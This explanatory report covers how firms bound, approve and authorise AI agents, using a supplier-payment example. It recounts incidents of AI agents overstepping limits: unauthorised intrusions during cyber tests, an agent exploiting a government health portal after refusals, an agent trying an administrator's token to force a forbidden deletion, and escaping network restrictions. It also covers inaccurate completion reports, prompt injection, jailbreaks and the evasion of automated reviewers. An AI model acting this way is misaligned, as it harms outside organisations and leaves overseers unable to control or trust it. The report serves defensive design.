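Reading a record doesn't change it, but any disclosure that results can't be undone. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent controls one way the data can leave, but doesn't undo the read or block other permitted routes. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads without review because they can't modify anything, and focuses on what the agent does afterwards. That is reasonable for a programmer's source code, but with medical or payroll records, the firm may have to justify the read itself. If an outside provider runs the model, the read also sends the records outside the firm's systems. The boundary should then come before the read, for example by releasing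 only the case the agent is working on and requiring approval for bulk access.

A draft can matter as much as a sent message if another program acts on it. If a scheduled job sends everything in a drafts folder at six o'clock, the drafting tool can in effect send email. Software teams have the same problem when a deployment system publishes any change placed in a certain folder. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without review, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that many risky changes escaped the reviewer this way in an outside test. The developer has to follow an output through any automation to the next point where someone must decide, so in the email example the approval belongs on the scheduled job.

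Small payments can avoid a review threshold. With a threshold of €5,000 per payment, 40 payments of €4,900 would move €196,000 without review. A cap on the running total limits the loss however many payments the agent makes. The payment service has to keep that total across all agents and tasks, or a new task would start again from zero. A cap will sometimes stop legitimate payments at the end of a busy month. The developer can reduce this by setting separate caps for each supplier and a higher one for the whole account.

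### Where each control sits

A spending threshold belongs in the payment service or at the bank. The equivalent for software is a protected branch, a setting that makes the server holding the code reject changes to the main version unless they meet certain conditions, such as another person's approval. OpenAI describes a coding agent that is assigned a bug fix and finds instructions in the repository to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The server's rules block those changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but its changes don't reach production.

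A payment service can also restrict destinations with a list of permitted payees, but such a list can be too strict. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a system that flags improper actions. In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms that the paper analyses, the false alarms arose because the user had named the recipient only in free text, which the list did not use. In two of those runs, the system also caught a real error. One was an attempt to send money to a placeholder instead of an account number.

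Network egress rules restrict outgoing connections from the machine where the agent runs. A proxy that all traffic must pass through can enforce them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) explains how the company configures its coding agent for its own staff. OpenAI's proxy allows connections to expected addresses, blocks others outright, including a public text-sharing site, and requires approval when the agent tries an unfamiliar one. Web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of contacting the live sites. Administrators set the main requirements centrally, and users can't override them.

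A sandbox can serve as an action boundary if the agent has to ask before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which the operating system enforces, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default the sandbox has no network access.

In a dry run, a program lists what a command would do without doing it. This helps most with bulk operations, where a short command can have a large effect. An agent at Anthropic once tried to stop processes on about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. A list of two thousand targets would have alerted most reviewers. Developers can also do a dry run of the policy. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a log-only mode, in which the gateway records what it would have refused in live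 traffic but refuses nothing. Developers can then correct the rules before enforcing them.

The program itself has to enforce human approval, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. For payments, outgoing emails and database changes, AWS recommends a workflow that pauses, sends a request to a reviewer and resumes only after an answer. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else. Developers should make sure that the workflow never treats a missing answer as approval.

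### Why the last checkpoint is the hardest to avoid

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, an agent might reach a payment service through its payment tool, a shell, a web browser or another agent. A check in the payment service covers all of these routes, including any the developer didn't think of. If the check is only in the payment tool, the developer has to find and close the other routes.

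*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents to compare written rules with a gate enforced at the protected resource. With the gate in place, agents requested something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every such request. Without the gate and with a neutral instruction file, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. In one of the five steps, an agent attempted a destructive operation seven times and tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent acknowledged in its final message that its rules required a second operator's confirmation. A check of the credential alone might have accepted the administrator's token.

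A distant checkpoint has little information about the task. A bank can enforce a maximum amount and a list of approved payees, but it can't determine whether the goods arrived. The harness has more of this information but is easier to bypass. The firm can use the harness to check whether a payment fits the task and rely on the bank to enforce the limits that must always hold.

### Boundaries that failed in 2026

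A boundary that exists only in the documentation protects nothing. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cause to a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the test environment. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. The models were supposed to break into fictional targets, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

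The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse. Anthropic thinks a model that knew it was online might have acted differently. One model recognised that its target was real and continued. A second considered that possibility but persuaded itself that the target was not real. The third, the most recent, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, but only after it had compromised a company's application. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but somebody should have tried to connect to the internet from inside the environment before the tests began, and somebody should have been watching the logs. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed anything.

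These models were assigned to attack computers, which few in-house agents are. The agent that entered an Australian government website in June had a more ordinary task. OpenAI was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. It requested statistics from a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and the portal refused some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

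The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the portal had blocked only some of the ways to make the server act. Limiting the agent to stored copies of web pages, as one of OpenAI's settings for its coding agent does, would have left it no live server to manipulate.

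Detection also came late. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

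In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain described a tension between persistence and staying in scope. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first error message. But to an agent in the middle of a task, an access refusal can look much like any other error, so a firm that rents a more persistent model should expect it to attempt actions outside its boundaries more often.

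### The case for and against human approval

A person can recognise that a renewal is a contract and can take responsibility for agreeing to it. These are good reasons to require human approval, but they apply only if the person examines each request. If agents make 1,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviewer needs about 8.3 hours. At five seconds each, the work takes 1.4 hours, but the reviewer can read little more than the name of the tool.

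Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% by August. Most requests are routine, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. In a more direct test commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

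The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. Employees protecting their own systems may do better. Still, a reviewer would have to be far more attentive than these testers to justify stopping an agent hundreds of times a day.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff had let their coding agent run any command that starts with the name of a common programming language, which permits almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists such workarounds among the security risks of asking for approval too often.

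At a conference in Washington on 21 October, two US officials disagreed about how closely people need to supervise agents (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, and emphasised keeping personal and law enforcement information inside the agency's networks. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He preferred to give agents few privileges, let them do the work and report back, and monitor the networks continuously.

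Rojas is right about the volume, but monitoring suits effects that somebody can stop or reverse in time. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent could send many payments or records in that time. Phogat's position is strongest for actions that nobody can stop or reverse in time, which may well be common given his agency's data.

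The two positions are compatible if people review only consequential actions. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues found that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce 72 requests, or 36 minutes of review at 30 seconds each. If a firm asked a person only about irreversible actions and Anthropic's 0.8% estimate held, the same 1,000 actions would produce eight requests, and a reviewer could spend four minutes on each in about half an hour.

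Meta applies a similar idea to code review. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the company's RADAR system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use, and that these caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of code reviewed by people. If RADAR keeps the low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people, much of that difference comes from the sorting. The sorting still frees reviewers for the changes that most need them.

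Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises above 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for code in a test environment, but a payment may be complete before anyone interrupts.

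### Automated reviewers

A developer can also send approval requests to a second model. In OpenAI's coding agent, the main agent asks for approval when it needs to leave the sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent decides and gives a reason. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox doesn't change.

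Trębacz and colleagues favor a separate reviewing agent because training rewards the main agent for completing tasks, so it may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge the proposed action. It approved 713 of the 720 requests in their snapshot. After four of the seven refusals, the main agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

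The reviewer must also be hard for the main agent to influence. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that tools return. This prevents a compromised agent from using its explanations to influence the reviewer, and it keeps instructions injected into a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

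The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through depends heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human testers | One clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
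| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three main categories | 0.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic and OpenAI supplied every figure except the last, which comes from Machine Heart's summary of an outside test. The figures are not comparable across rows because the tests differ in difficulty and in the version of the reviewer. But the high figure for ambiguous requests is consistent with Anthropic's misses, most of which concerned whether the user had consented. An automated second decision appears weakest on vague requests, where a second decision matters most.

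In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone, so having a distracted person review every command as well would have added very little. The study did not include a rested reviewer who gets only a few requests a day.

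Automated review can also be inconsistent. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, runs the same case through its reviewer repeatedly, and when the verdicts differ, it usually finds that the policy was too vague. Trębacz and colleagues found that someone could sometimes mislead their reviewer into approving a command, and they don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees. They add that it would not reliably catch a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer therefore makes sense for the many moderate-risk requests. For a large payment or a change to production systems, it can screen requests before a person decides.

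### What the approval covers

A reviewer needs to know an action's effect to judge it. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service. "Use the payment tool?" is easy to approve without thinking, whereas "Pay €4,800 to Northgate Ltd at a bank account added yesterday" gives the reviewer a reason to stop. Reviewing a whole plan may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though many of those rejections probably reflect taste, not safety.

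The reviewer should not rely only on information from the agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, OpenAI's coding agent reported a task complete in 11 of 36 steps where its work passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. To check a change of bank details, the reviewer can call the supplier on a number the firm already has. At the October conference, Dan Carroll of Dell Federal recommended such calls for any request involving sensitive data or access.

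The system must also use the exact item that was approved. An agent could show a reviewer one version of a payment file and submit another, through error or manipulation. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with agents that develop trading strategies, by replacing an approved strategy with one that behaved the same but was not identical. Without a check that the strategy was the approved one, the replacement got through in 22 of 30 cases. In the other eight, the agent did not go on to request its use. With the check, no replacements got through.

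For the payer agent, the approval record would contain the supplier, the account number, the amount and the invoice number, and would expire after a day. The payment service would compare each payment with that record and refuse it if any of those details had changed.

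## Whose authority an agent acts under

The payment service in the supplier example can check a payment against an approved invoice, but it also has to identify who is requesting it. The payer agent could log in as the clerk who started the task, use an account that several agents share, or have its own identity. The choice affects what the agent can access and what the firm can find out afterwards.

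### Three ways to give an agent access

An article that the security company Wing contributed to The Hacker News describes a company of about 1,000 employees whose marketing team used an agent to analyse customer behaviour. The company had given the agent broad access so that it could serve people in different roles. When John, a new hire with deliberately limited permissions, asked it to analyse churn (customer loss), the agent returned detailed data about specific customers that John could not have opened himself. The database had checked only the agent's permissions. Wing sells a product that looks for such gaps and does not name the company, so the story is more an illustration than evidence, although the mechanism is ordinary.

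In-house agents often run under a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Its keys tend to last a long time, and its permissions have to cover every request the agent might receive. If several agents share the account, the log doesn't show which of them acted. Michael Scott, security chief of the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that investigators can't tell from a record of a service account opening sensitive data who authorised the access or why.

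The agent could borrow John's login instead. The database would then refuse it the customer data, which fixes the leak, but the log would attribute everything the agent did to John, including steps he knew nothing about. The agent could also use everything its user can, which is a lot if the user is a finance director. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction so that they can't later deny it. Scott wants firms to trust an agent less than the person using it, because the agent may use its access in ways that person never had in mind.

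Under the third arrangement, the agent has its own identifier and keys, which no person or other agent uses. The firm can then trace the agent's actions, but this alone would not have kept the data from John. Each request also has to carry the user's identity, so that the database can check both the agent and the user.

| Arrangement | What John can obtain through the agent | Whom the database log identifies |
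|---|---|---|
| Agent borrows John's login | Whatever John can open | John, even for the agent's own choices |
| Shared service account | Whatever the account can open | The account |
| Agent's own identity only | Whatever the agent can open | The agent |
| Agent's identity plus John's | Only what both can open | Both |

### The intersection rule

With both identities in the request, the database can apply a stricter rule. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of the user's rights, the agent's ceiling and the task's scope. The ceiling is the most that the organisation lets this agent do for anyone. For John's request, the sets might look like this:

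```
John's rights      U = {campaign results, churn totals, edit reports}
Agent's ceiling    A = {campaign results, churn totals, customer records}
Task's scope       T = {churn totals, customer records}

Effective authority    U ∩ A ∩ T = {churn totals}
```

John's own rights exclude the customer records. The ceiling prevents the agent from editing reports for him, and the campaign results are excluded because a churn analysis doesn't need them. If a senior analyst who can read and export customer records makes the same request, the result is {churn totals, customer records}. She can still export the records herself, but the agent can't do it for her. In NVIDIA's similar *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, a delegation record gives the agent a subset of the user's permissions for each engagement, and the agent never has "a separate authority".

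The rule can be too strict. Churn totals come from customer records, so if the agent had to calculate them itself, John's lack of access would block a legitimate analysis. The company can offer a reporting tool that reads the records under the tool's own authority and returns only totals. Like the compiler in Hardy's case, the tool has more authority than its user, but it performs one fixed calculation, and John can't use it to look up individual customers.

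It can also be too loose, because it tests each permission separately. An assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can determine whether a user is allowed to see such a combined answer. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting combined information one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

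Some tasks, such as an invoice run that starts automatically every night, have no user, so the firm has to decide whose rights go into the calculation. It could give the scheduled job an owner in the accounts department and a written set of rights. If it leaves the user's rights out, only the ceiling and the task's scope limit the agent, and anyone who can edit the schedule can use the agent's authority.

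### Narrowing authority at each delegation

A sub-agent should receive no more than its subtask needs. Suppose the senior analyst's agent, which can read churn totals and customer records, asks a sub-agent to draw a chart. The chart needs only the totals:

{churn totals, customer records} ∩ {churn totals} = {churn totals}

If the charting agent then fails or comes under an attacker's control, it can't open the customer records.

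Limits on an agent's authority can be lost when it passes a request to another agent. Surapani and colleagues describe how this could happen with invoices. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the original permission was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service has authenticated its caller correctly, but nothing it received shows the limit. The request therefore has to include the limit in a form that the payment service can check.

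A token, the digital pass that carries a permission, may stay valid after its task is finished, or it may expire partway through, and someone then has to approve the work again. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying authority to the task's progress and the number of uses as well as to time, since a call that is proper as the first step may not be as the fiftieth.

### From a request to a credential

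*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give agents identities and credentials. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. John's request could follow a sequence that combines this approach with the task tokens in OpenAI's enterprise guide.

First, the program that runs the agent proves its identity. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, a provisioning service can check where the program is running and whether anyone has altered it. The credential establishes only identity and gives no right to read John's data, so a thief who obtained it would still need authority for a task.

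John's request then creates a task, and the harness receives a task token that records the agent, the user, the purpose and the permitted scope. When the model requests a database query, the harness exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works only at that database. With invented values, the two might contain:

```
TASK TOKEN                       ACCESS CREDENTIAL
agent:    churn-analyst          agent:    churn-analyst
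user:     john                   user:     john
purpose:  churn analysis         resource: analytics database
allows:   read churn totals      allows:   read churn totals
expires:  in 2 hours             expires:  in 5 minutes
```

The exchange lets the company refuse a request early. If the model sends a request for customer records, the token service can decline to issue a credential, and without one the request has no authority to access the database.

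A credential broker keeps the credential out of the model's context. The model outputs the query, and the broker attaches the credential, makes the call and returns only the result. In NVIDIA's version, the credential never enters the agent's process. Kasselman and colleagues likewise forbid giving the model access to credentials, because injected text could lead it to disclose them. The broker protects against theft more than misuse, since a manipulated agent can still send it any query that the credential allows.

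Finally, the database verifies the credential and decides whether to allow the query, and it must do both for every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that initial authorization. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time.

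Many agents use a static API key instead of this sequence. An API key is a string of characters that lets whoever sends it call a service. According to NIST, such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short-lived credential limits how long a stolen copy works. A proof-of-possession token also requires the sender to prove that it has a matching private key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. Neither shows that the agent had a good reason to make the call.

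NVIDIA's model requires three independent layers to agree before an agent acts:

| Layer | What it checks | Example from John's request |
|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Can the agent's workspace connect to this destination? | The analytics database, but no outside websites |
| Service authentication | Are the credentials for this service valid and limited in scope? | A current credential for the database |
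| Action class | May this type of agent take this kind of action here? | Searching and reading, but no edits |

If injected text causes the agent to try to post the churn totals on an outside website, the network layer blocks the post, even if the agent has a login there. But the layers do not determine whether John's task needs the data. NVIDIA sets action classes for each blueprint, a template for a type of deployment, so the limit for a particular task has to come from the delegation record.

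NVIDIA also requires human review whenever the agent handles untrusted data, takes a write action or produces output that another agent will use without a person checking it. Taken literally, this would require review of every invoice the reader agent extracts, and a busy firm's reviewers could hardly check them all carefully.

### Standards and official guidance

Most of this machinery builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. OAuth describes permissions through labels called scopes. A scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the task. Several newer standards and drafts fill in parts of the missing information:

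| Standard or draft | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Swaps one token for another, for example to act on a user's behalf at a different service |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Gives details of a transaction, such as payee and amount |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the user and the context of a request through a chain of services |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's sign-on service vouch for a user to another application |
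| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Identify the program that is running |
| AuthZEN | Gives services a common way to ask a policy system for a decision |

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, combine existing standards and emerging specifications instead of inventing a protocol. They don't cover how to translate a task described in ordinary language into permissions. That translation produces the task's scope, which is probably the hardest of the three sets to get right. A token can carry the permission "read churn totals" reliably across five services, but a person or a system still has to decide that a churn analysis needs no more than that.

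By 9 September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a good deal and may not become a standard.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper covers only agents inside enterprises and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Among other things, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offers a summary of the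 comments and an online resource hub, but the project description is still to come.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the Australian guidance on 1 May with its other co-authors, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own keys and listing it in a trusted registry. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and each delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

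Under the same guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The payer agent would not qualify, however well the firm managed the agent's identity. A firm that deploys one anyway can still use the recommendations on keys and delegation, but it can't claim that the agencies endorse the deployment.

### When the orchestrator has no right to pay

The narrowing rule seems to fail in the supplier example. The orchestrator assigns payments to the payer, but the firm has given the orchestrator no payment rights because it handles text from strangers' emails. If a sub-agent may hold only the rights its parent holds, the payer can't have the right to pay either.

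If the firm gave the orchestrator payment rights to delegate, a fraudulent email that misled the orchestrator could cause a payment directly. If the firm instead gave the payer a permanent right to pay anyone, the payer would become a confused deputy as soon as the orchestrator passed on a bad request.

A better solution separates the power to use a permission from the power to pass it on. When the clerk approves invoice 314, for €4,800 to Northgate Ltd, an approval service turns the approval record into a signed grant for that one payment. Nobody can alter the grant undetected, and it names the payer as the only agent that can use it. The payment service accepts the grant only with proof of the payer's private key. The orchestrator can deliver the grant, but can't use it, raise the amount or produce another.

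| Who | May use | May pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Approval of invoices | Grants for approved invoices |
| Orchestrator | Invoice status | The grant for invoice 314, to the payer |
| Payer | The grant for invoice 314 | Nothing |

The narrowing rule then needs only a small change. A sub-agent may use only the authority its parent may pass on, and every grant must trace back to someone entitled to make it. Authority still narrows at each step, from paying all approved invoices to making one payment. The orchestrator's lack of payment rights no longer matters, because it only passes the authority on.

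Many firms separate approving an invoice from releasing the money, so the clerk may have no payment right in the bank's system. If the agent had only the rights it shared with the clerk, it could not make the payment. The firm therefore has to define the clerk's relevant right as the power to authorise this payment by approving its invoice, and let the approval service issue the grant on the firm's behalf.

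Several existing ideas support such an arrangement. Surapani and colleagues point out that classical models of delegation treat who may delegate a right as a separate question. They also describe macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions on how, when and by whom they may be used. Restricting a macaroon to the payer would make it a sealed grant. Without that restriction, the orchestrator could use the token itself. Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, part of a proposed Agent Identity Protocol, carry the agent's identity, its narrowed authority and evidence of each earlier delegation in one chain. They would help the payment service trace the grant, but the firm must still make sure that only the payer can use it.

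Object capabilities, which Hardy favoured for his compiler, need the same addition. In the simplest form, anyone who holds a reference to a resource can use it, so an orchestrator that carried a payment reference could pay. To prevent this, a developer can seal the reference so that only the payer can open it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces object capabilities all the way from the user to the tool.

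The IETF draft describes one method that could help with the last step, in which an agent signs each request with its private key and can include a fingerprint of a transaction token in the signature. The payment service could use this to confirm that the payer sent that grant with that request. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes a related division for software development, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers. These are mostly early proposals, and a firm that wants sealed grants today will probably have to build part of the system itself.

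A firm whose agents all work inside its own network may not need to send a token through the orchestrator. The orchestrator can pass only the invoice number, and the payer can collect the grant from the approval service. This is simpler, and the orchestrator can't lose or leak the token because it never holds it.

With either design, the orchestrator can still delay a payment or fail to request it. It might also request the same payment twice, so the payment service has to mark each grant as used. A sealed grant doesn't help if the clerk has approved a fraudulent invoice, because the seal protects the approved account number from alteration whether it belongs to Northgate or to a criminal.

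### Tracing an action back to a person

OpenAI recommends keeping evidence that connects each consequential action and its effect to the task, the agent's runtime and the person or system that started the work. For invoice 314, the firm would need to connect the clerk's approval, the grant, the orchestrator's handover, the payer's request and the bank's response. A shared task number makes this possible even when each system keeps its own log. It also lets investigators distinguish a payment the service blocked from one that went through.

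The Australian guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log accurately records actions by a trusted agent with valid credentials, so nothing in it looks wrong. Recording the task behind each action would make the contract changes easier to notice, because no employee had asked for them. The agencies also advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that they can't alter the record of their own actions.

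Full records raise privacy problems because prompts and tool results may contain customer data. OpenAI suggests keeping identifiers and decisions while removing or protecting sensitive content. A bank or another outside company may not need the whole chain. The firm can keep the clerk's name in its own records and give the bank a reference number.

A complete chain proves that the clerk approved the payment, but not that anyone considered it first. NIST warns that approving by habit undermines the accountability that approval is supposed to provide.

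### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Suppose the firm discovers at 14:00 that the payer agent is sending money to the wrong supplier. Stopping the agent's process ends its loop, but a credential issued at 13:58 may stay valid until 14:03. Until it expires, another service that already holds it, or an attacker with a usable copy, can keep making payments. Revoking the credential prevents new payments with it, but the agent's loop continues, and the agent may have other credentials or have already assigned work to another agent. OpenAI therefore treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations and wants responders to be able to do both.

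Revoking access without stopping the agent can make matters worse. The revocation looks like an authentication error to the agent, which may then search for other access tokens, as the agent in Anthropic's incident log did. The firm should stop the process and block new credentials at the same time, then cancel existing sessions and notify the services that accept them. It also has to find any sub-agents that received authority from the payer, because ending a parent process doesn't necessarily end the work it has delegated.

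Kasselman and colleagues see short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, since they soon expire anyway. This works less well the faster the agent acts. At one payment every ten seconds, a five-minute credential allows up to 30 payments after a failed revocation, and a one-hour credential allows up to 360. A payment service should therefore also check that the grant is still valid before each payment. The check adds a little delay and makes the service depend on another system, but this is reasonable when the bank may not be able to return the money.

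Surapani and colleagues distinguish four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended agent can't obtain new authority, but its record remains, so investigators can still connect old actions to it. Hastily deleting the identity could destroy that connection. Payments that the bank has already accepted need separate treatment, because stopping the payer or revoking its credentials won't recall them.

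## Why orchestrators are separated from specialists

In the supplier example, the reader agent opens email from strangers but can't pay anyone. A separate payer agent moves the money and never opens the mailbox. One agent with both tools would be simpler to build, but developers use two because an attacker may take control of the reader through a fraudulent email, and they want to limit what the attacker could do with it.

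### What counts as role separation

Some ways of dividing work look like role separation on a diagram but don't stop one agent from completing a harmful sequence alone.

Developers often divide work between agents to get better results. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) list several benefits of having one component plan and another execute: the agent's behaviour is easier to predict, a model tends to reason better when it has to write out the whole plan first, and a smaller model can carry out many of the steps. An organisation could get all of these benefits without restricting each agent's access, but if every agent used the same administrator login, an invoice specialist could delete the customer database.

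A developer can also ask one model to play several personas in a single conversation, such as a clerk who processes invoices and a reviewer who checks them. Everything the clerk reads is then in the reviewer's context too, and the harness accepts the same tool calls from either persona.

Separating orchestrators from specialists resembles separation of duties in accounting. The employee who approves a payment isn't the one who makes it, so fraud requires two people to conspire, and both risk their jobs. Two agents provide weaker protection than two employees because they have nothing to lose and, if they run on the same model, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. The protection therefore depends on what each agent can access. A firm that also wants independent judgement has to get it from a person or a fixed rule.

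Agents can also get around the accounting rule while keeping every call within its limits. The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns that agents may combine individually authorised calls into an unauthorised outcome. An agent that can register new suppliers and approve small invoices could do this, even if each permission looked harmless when it was granted.

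### The argument and its weak points

Orchestrators are separated from specialists because an agent that reads untrusted content may come under the control of whoever wrote it. Even then, the agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. Serious harm usually requires a combination of exposure to untrusted content, access to something sensitive and an outward action. A developer who doesn't give one agent all three should therefore prevent most serious harm, even if an attacker completely controls an agent.

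There is good evidence that attackers can take control. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own safety rules. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker keeps revising in response to failures. Willison's review, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), says these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero. In a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, human attackers beat all 12 defences.

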